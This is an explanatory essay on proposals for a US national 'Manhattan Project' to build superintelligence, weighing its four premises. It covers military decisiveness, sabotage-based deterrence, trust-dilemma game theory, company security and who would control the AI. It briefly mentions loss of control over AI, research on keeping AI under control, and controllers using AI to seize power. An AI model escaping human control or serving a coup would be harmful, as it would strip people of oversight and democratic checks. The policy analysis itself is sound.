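The steps the commission proposed were much milder than the name suggests. It wanted the government to be able to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, with funding from Congress. It also asked for a "DX rating", the highest priority in a defence purchasing system. Suppliers must fill orders with this rating before others. Neither step would create a government laboratory or give the government ownership of a model.

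The commission also left the target unclear. It defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive field, then added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Those are very different machines, and a programme's planners would need to know which one they were building. When Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners that February, the proposal had not been dropped, but the administration and Congress preferred a light touch with AI companies.

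A more detailed plan, *America's Superintelligence Project*, followed in April. Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces soldiers, to work out how a national project to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could function. They concluded that if one department oversaw the project, it would probably have to be the Department of Energy, but that AI companies would have to do the technical work.

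Harris and Harris suggest that private investors should pay for most of the project and share the profits from any models it can safely sell, while the government pays for security, oversight and research on keeping the AI under control. One reason is the cost. The largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to nearly 20 per cent of the federal government's discretionary budget. The case for private money has become stronger since, because four companies alone planned about $730 billion of capital spending for 2026.

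The advocates of an AI Manhattan Project propose one that investors would mostly fund, whereas the government owned and paid for the original. Aschenbrenner admits that his version would be "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction.

### The argument in four steps

The case for a national project depends on four premises:

1. Advanced AI will give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage.
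2. That country can keep its lead by concentrating the work and guarding it.
3. Companies can't guard the work properly or slow it down when they should.
4. A single government project could do both.

A government might have good reasons to regulate AI even if some of these four claims are false, but all four must be true to justify having it run AI development.

### Would AI be decisive in war?

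Aschenbrenner thinks that superintelligence will probably make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could decide a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, give examples of how AI could provide a decisive advantage. It might track submarines through the ocean, find every mobile missile launcher, or run a missile defence that nothing gets through. Other weapons, such as a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure, would in their view be terrible but not decisive, because a country with its nuclear missiles intact could still retaliate.

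*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the first premise requires AI to improve military power very suddenly and to defeat nuclear deterrence. If AI spread gradually through the economy, as steam power and factories did, other countries could keep up.

Many economists would expect AI to develop gradually. On this view AI is an input to thousands of industries, like electricity, and no country needed a Manhattan Project for electricity. The US military paid for the forerunner of the internet, but universities did most of the work and nobody ended up with a monopoly. The usual reply is that frontier AI has a bottleneck that electricity lacked, because training needs scarce chips and enormous data centres. This is a good reason to think a government could control AI, but it doesn't show that AI would win a war.

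Specialists disagree about deterrence as well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. It also cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, who put the chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50 per cent. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of that point. The survey gives some support to the idea of a sudden leap, but AI researchers have no special knowledge of how to protect nuclear forces, for example by hiding submarines.

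The bomb was less decisive at first than people now assume. The United States had a monopoly for four years, but in 1947 it had only 13 weapons, most of them unassembled, and the Soviet Union still blockaded Berlin in 1948.

### Could one country keep its lead?

Germany and Japan seem to have learned little about the Manhattan Project, but a government couldn't count on keeping a superintelligence project secret from its rivals. Harris and Harris found that everyone they asked, from intelligence officials to hardware specialists, agreed that the project's energy use would reveal it. Spreading the work over several sites wouldn't help, because rivals could attack the communication links between them.

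This is a problem for the first premise. Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI would be decisive and China knew it, China would have strong reason to stop an American project before it finished, even at the risk of a limited war. They see only three reasons it might not try. China might not understand what AI could do, but the argument for racing assumes that it does. It might not know about the project, but the project would be too big to hide. Or it might expect to win the race itself, in which case the American lead can't be very large.

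Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country tries to gain dominance, its rivals sabotage the project with cyberattacks on a training run or, at worst, missile strikes on a data centre. They think AI powers are already in this position. They want countries to make clear what would provoke a response, give others some view into their data centres, and build those centres far from cities.

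Sabotaging a data centre may be cheap. A former special forces operator told Harris and Harris that he could destroy a vital part of a large data centre, built for about $2 billion, for under $20,000. The centre's head of security thought repairs would take six months to a year. The method is blacked out in their report, so readers can't check the claim. They add that simple, inexpensive equipment would block the cheapest version of the attack.

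Timing makes this form of deterrence less stable than the nuclear kind. A country can wait until it sees incoming missiles before deciding to retaliate, but it has to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds, which requires judging how close its rival is. Rendall and colleagues note that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often badly wrong. A government could easily attack a harmless training run or miss a dangerous one.

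Harris and Harris reply that companies face the same theft and sabotage without a national project. That would be true if rivals responded only to what the technology can do, but they will also consider its purpose, which a government reveals by announcing a race to superintelligence.

### Could rivals agree not to race?

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead. Racing could bring war, loss of control over the AI or the end of democracy at home, so each country would prefer that nobody raced. It races only because it thinks the other will. With made-up scores, and country A's first, the choice looks like this:

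| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is then worth 4p to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so A should hold back if p is more than one half. Inspections that let A check on B would raise p, which is why Katzke and Futerman emphasize verification so strongly.

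Their conclusion is sensitive to how bad it is to be left behind. If A scores −4 for holding back while B races, instead of 0, it should hold back only when

4p − 4(1 − p) > 1 + 2p

which means that p must be more than five sixths. So the more decisive AI is, the more certain each side has to be about the other. The same assumption that makes racing dangerous also makes an agreement harder to reach.

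Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy. Today, however, the leading companies develop their most powerful models and their commercial products together, so an inspector would have to distinguish a forbidden training run from one for the next version of a chatbot.

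Harris and Harris say that no national security professional they spoke to takes cooperation with China or Russia seriously, partly because Russia broke an earlier missile treaty. They would accept an agreement only if tamper-proof chips could enforce it without trust. They recommend developing such chips, even though they think the technology is years away.

### Is anyone else racing?

All this assumes that a rival is trying to build superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence. Harris and Harris think it is. Their evidence includes China's commitment of a trillion yuan to AI infrastructure in January 2025, worth about $137 billion at market exchange rates or $275 billion after allowing for lower Chinese prices. They also cite reports that DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports to stop them travelling abroad. These are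 signs that China wants a strong AI industry and guards its secrets, but a country could do both without pursuing superintelligence.

The wartime comparison should make people careful here. Germany decided against a full bomb programme in June 1942, around the time the US Army took over the American one, so the United States spent most of its money on the bomb after that decision. German officials expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers elsewhere.

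Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, was among those who worked long hours to close this "missile gap". In 1961 a new estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, while the United States had about 40.

Intelligence agencies can also underestimate a rival's progress. Some American estimates predicted that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build its first atomic bomb, but it took four years. These cases don't show what China is doing, but finding out would cost very little compared with a national project.

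### Can companies do the job?

Harris and Harris believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. One researcher told them that colleagues joked theirs was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on all of it. They also cite public cases, such as that of a former Google engineer who stole trade secrets for Chinese companies. Their strongest evidence comes from unnamed employees and blacked-out passages, so it is hard to assess whether "every" and "almost certainly" are justified. The general claim is believable, because less skilled intruders have often broken into companies.

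Aschenbrenner argues that no company could on its own hold off China's intelligence services. He wants strict vetting, constant monitoring and guarded data centres, with help from American intelligence. All these measures need government help, but the government wouldn't have to direct the research to provide it. Harris and Harris recommend tightening security at the existing companies even if there is never a national project.

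He also feared that competition would push companies to rush through the most dangerous period, since a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. In 2026 the companies showed more restraint than he expected, as OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work on their own. Most of the pauses were short, but Congress could help the companies slow down together by passing an antitrust exemption or a law on when they may train new models. The third premise is therefore a decent argument for regulation and security assistance, but it falls well short of justifying a government takeover.

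### Would a single state project do better?

Advocates of a government project have their own doubts about how well it would be run. Aschenbrenner writes that he is "not confident that a government project would be competent" at handling the dangers of superintelligence, although he thinks start-ups would be worse. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists whom Harris and Harris asked, including some inside the government, thought the government would be bad at running such a project day to day. They would limit officials to general supervision and oversight of security, control of the AI and the chain of command. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* adds that a careless central project might harm national security more than it helped.

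Merging the companies would end the race between them. A single project with a year's lead over China could spend six months on safety tests without another American company overtaking it. But if China were only weeks behind, the project would face much the same pressure as a company does now.

A merger would also remove a useful check, like the one Los Alamos and Livermore provided on each other. A national project could keep rival teams, as Groves did with uranium enrichment, but it would have to pay for work it expected to discard.

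The hardest problem is who would control the resulting AI. Aschenbrenner thinks a company's chief executive obviously shouldn't command what may be the most powerful weapon in the world. He trusts the constitution, the courts and the military's traditions, which have lasted for centuries, whereas OpenAI's special board failed its first test. He observes that the American armed forces could already seize power, and that one thing stopping them is that generals can refuse illegal orders.

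In a footnote, however, he warns that the head of an AI company could stage a coup without the staff's cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. The same would be true of a president if AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, because their refusal would matter less. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI strong enough to dominate other countries would also let its controllers dominate their own. Harris and Harris worry that a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history.

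Both sets of advocates propose safeguards. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's senior officials, because he says Congress and even the vice-president knew nothing about the Manhattan Project. He is only partly right, because Truman didn't know as vice-president, but his predecessor, Henry Wallace, had sat in Roosevelt's policy group. Harris and Harris want several people to approve any major decision, researchers to have a direct line to the overseers, and someone to have the power to stop the work. They insist that these safeguards must be in place before the AI is powerful enough to need them.

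They also want very few people to know about major decisions, to prevent leaks. Having both would be difficult, because people can't object to a decision they haven't heard about. The Manhattan Project's leaders usually chose secrecy, and that allowed Groves to hold back Szilard's petition, which never reached the president.
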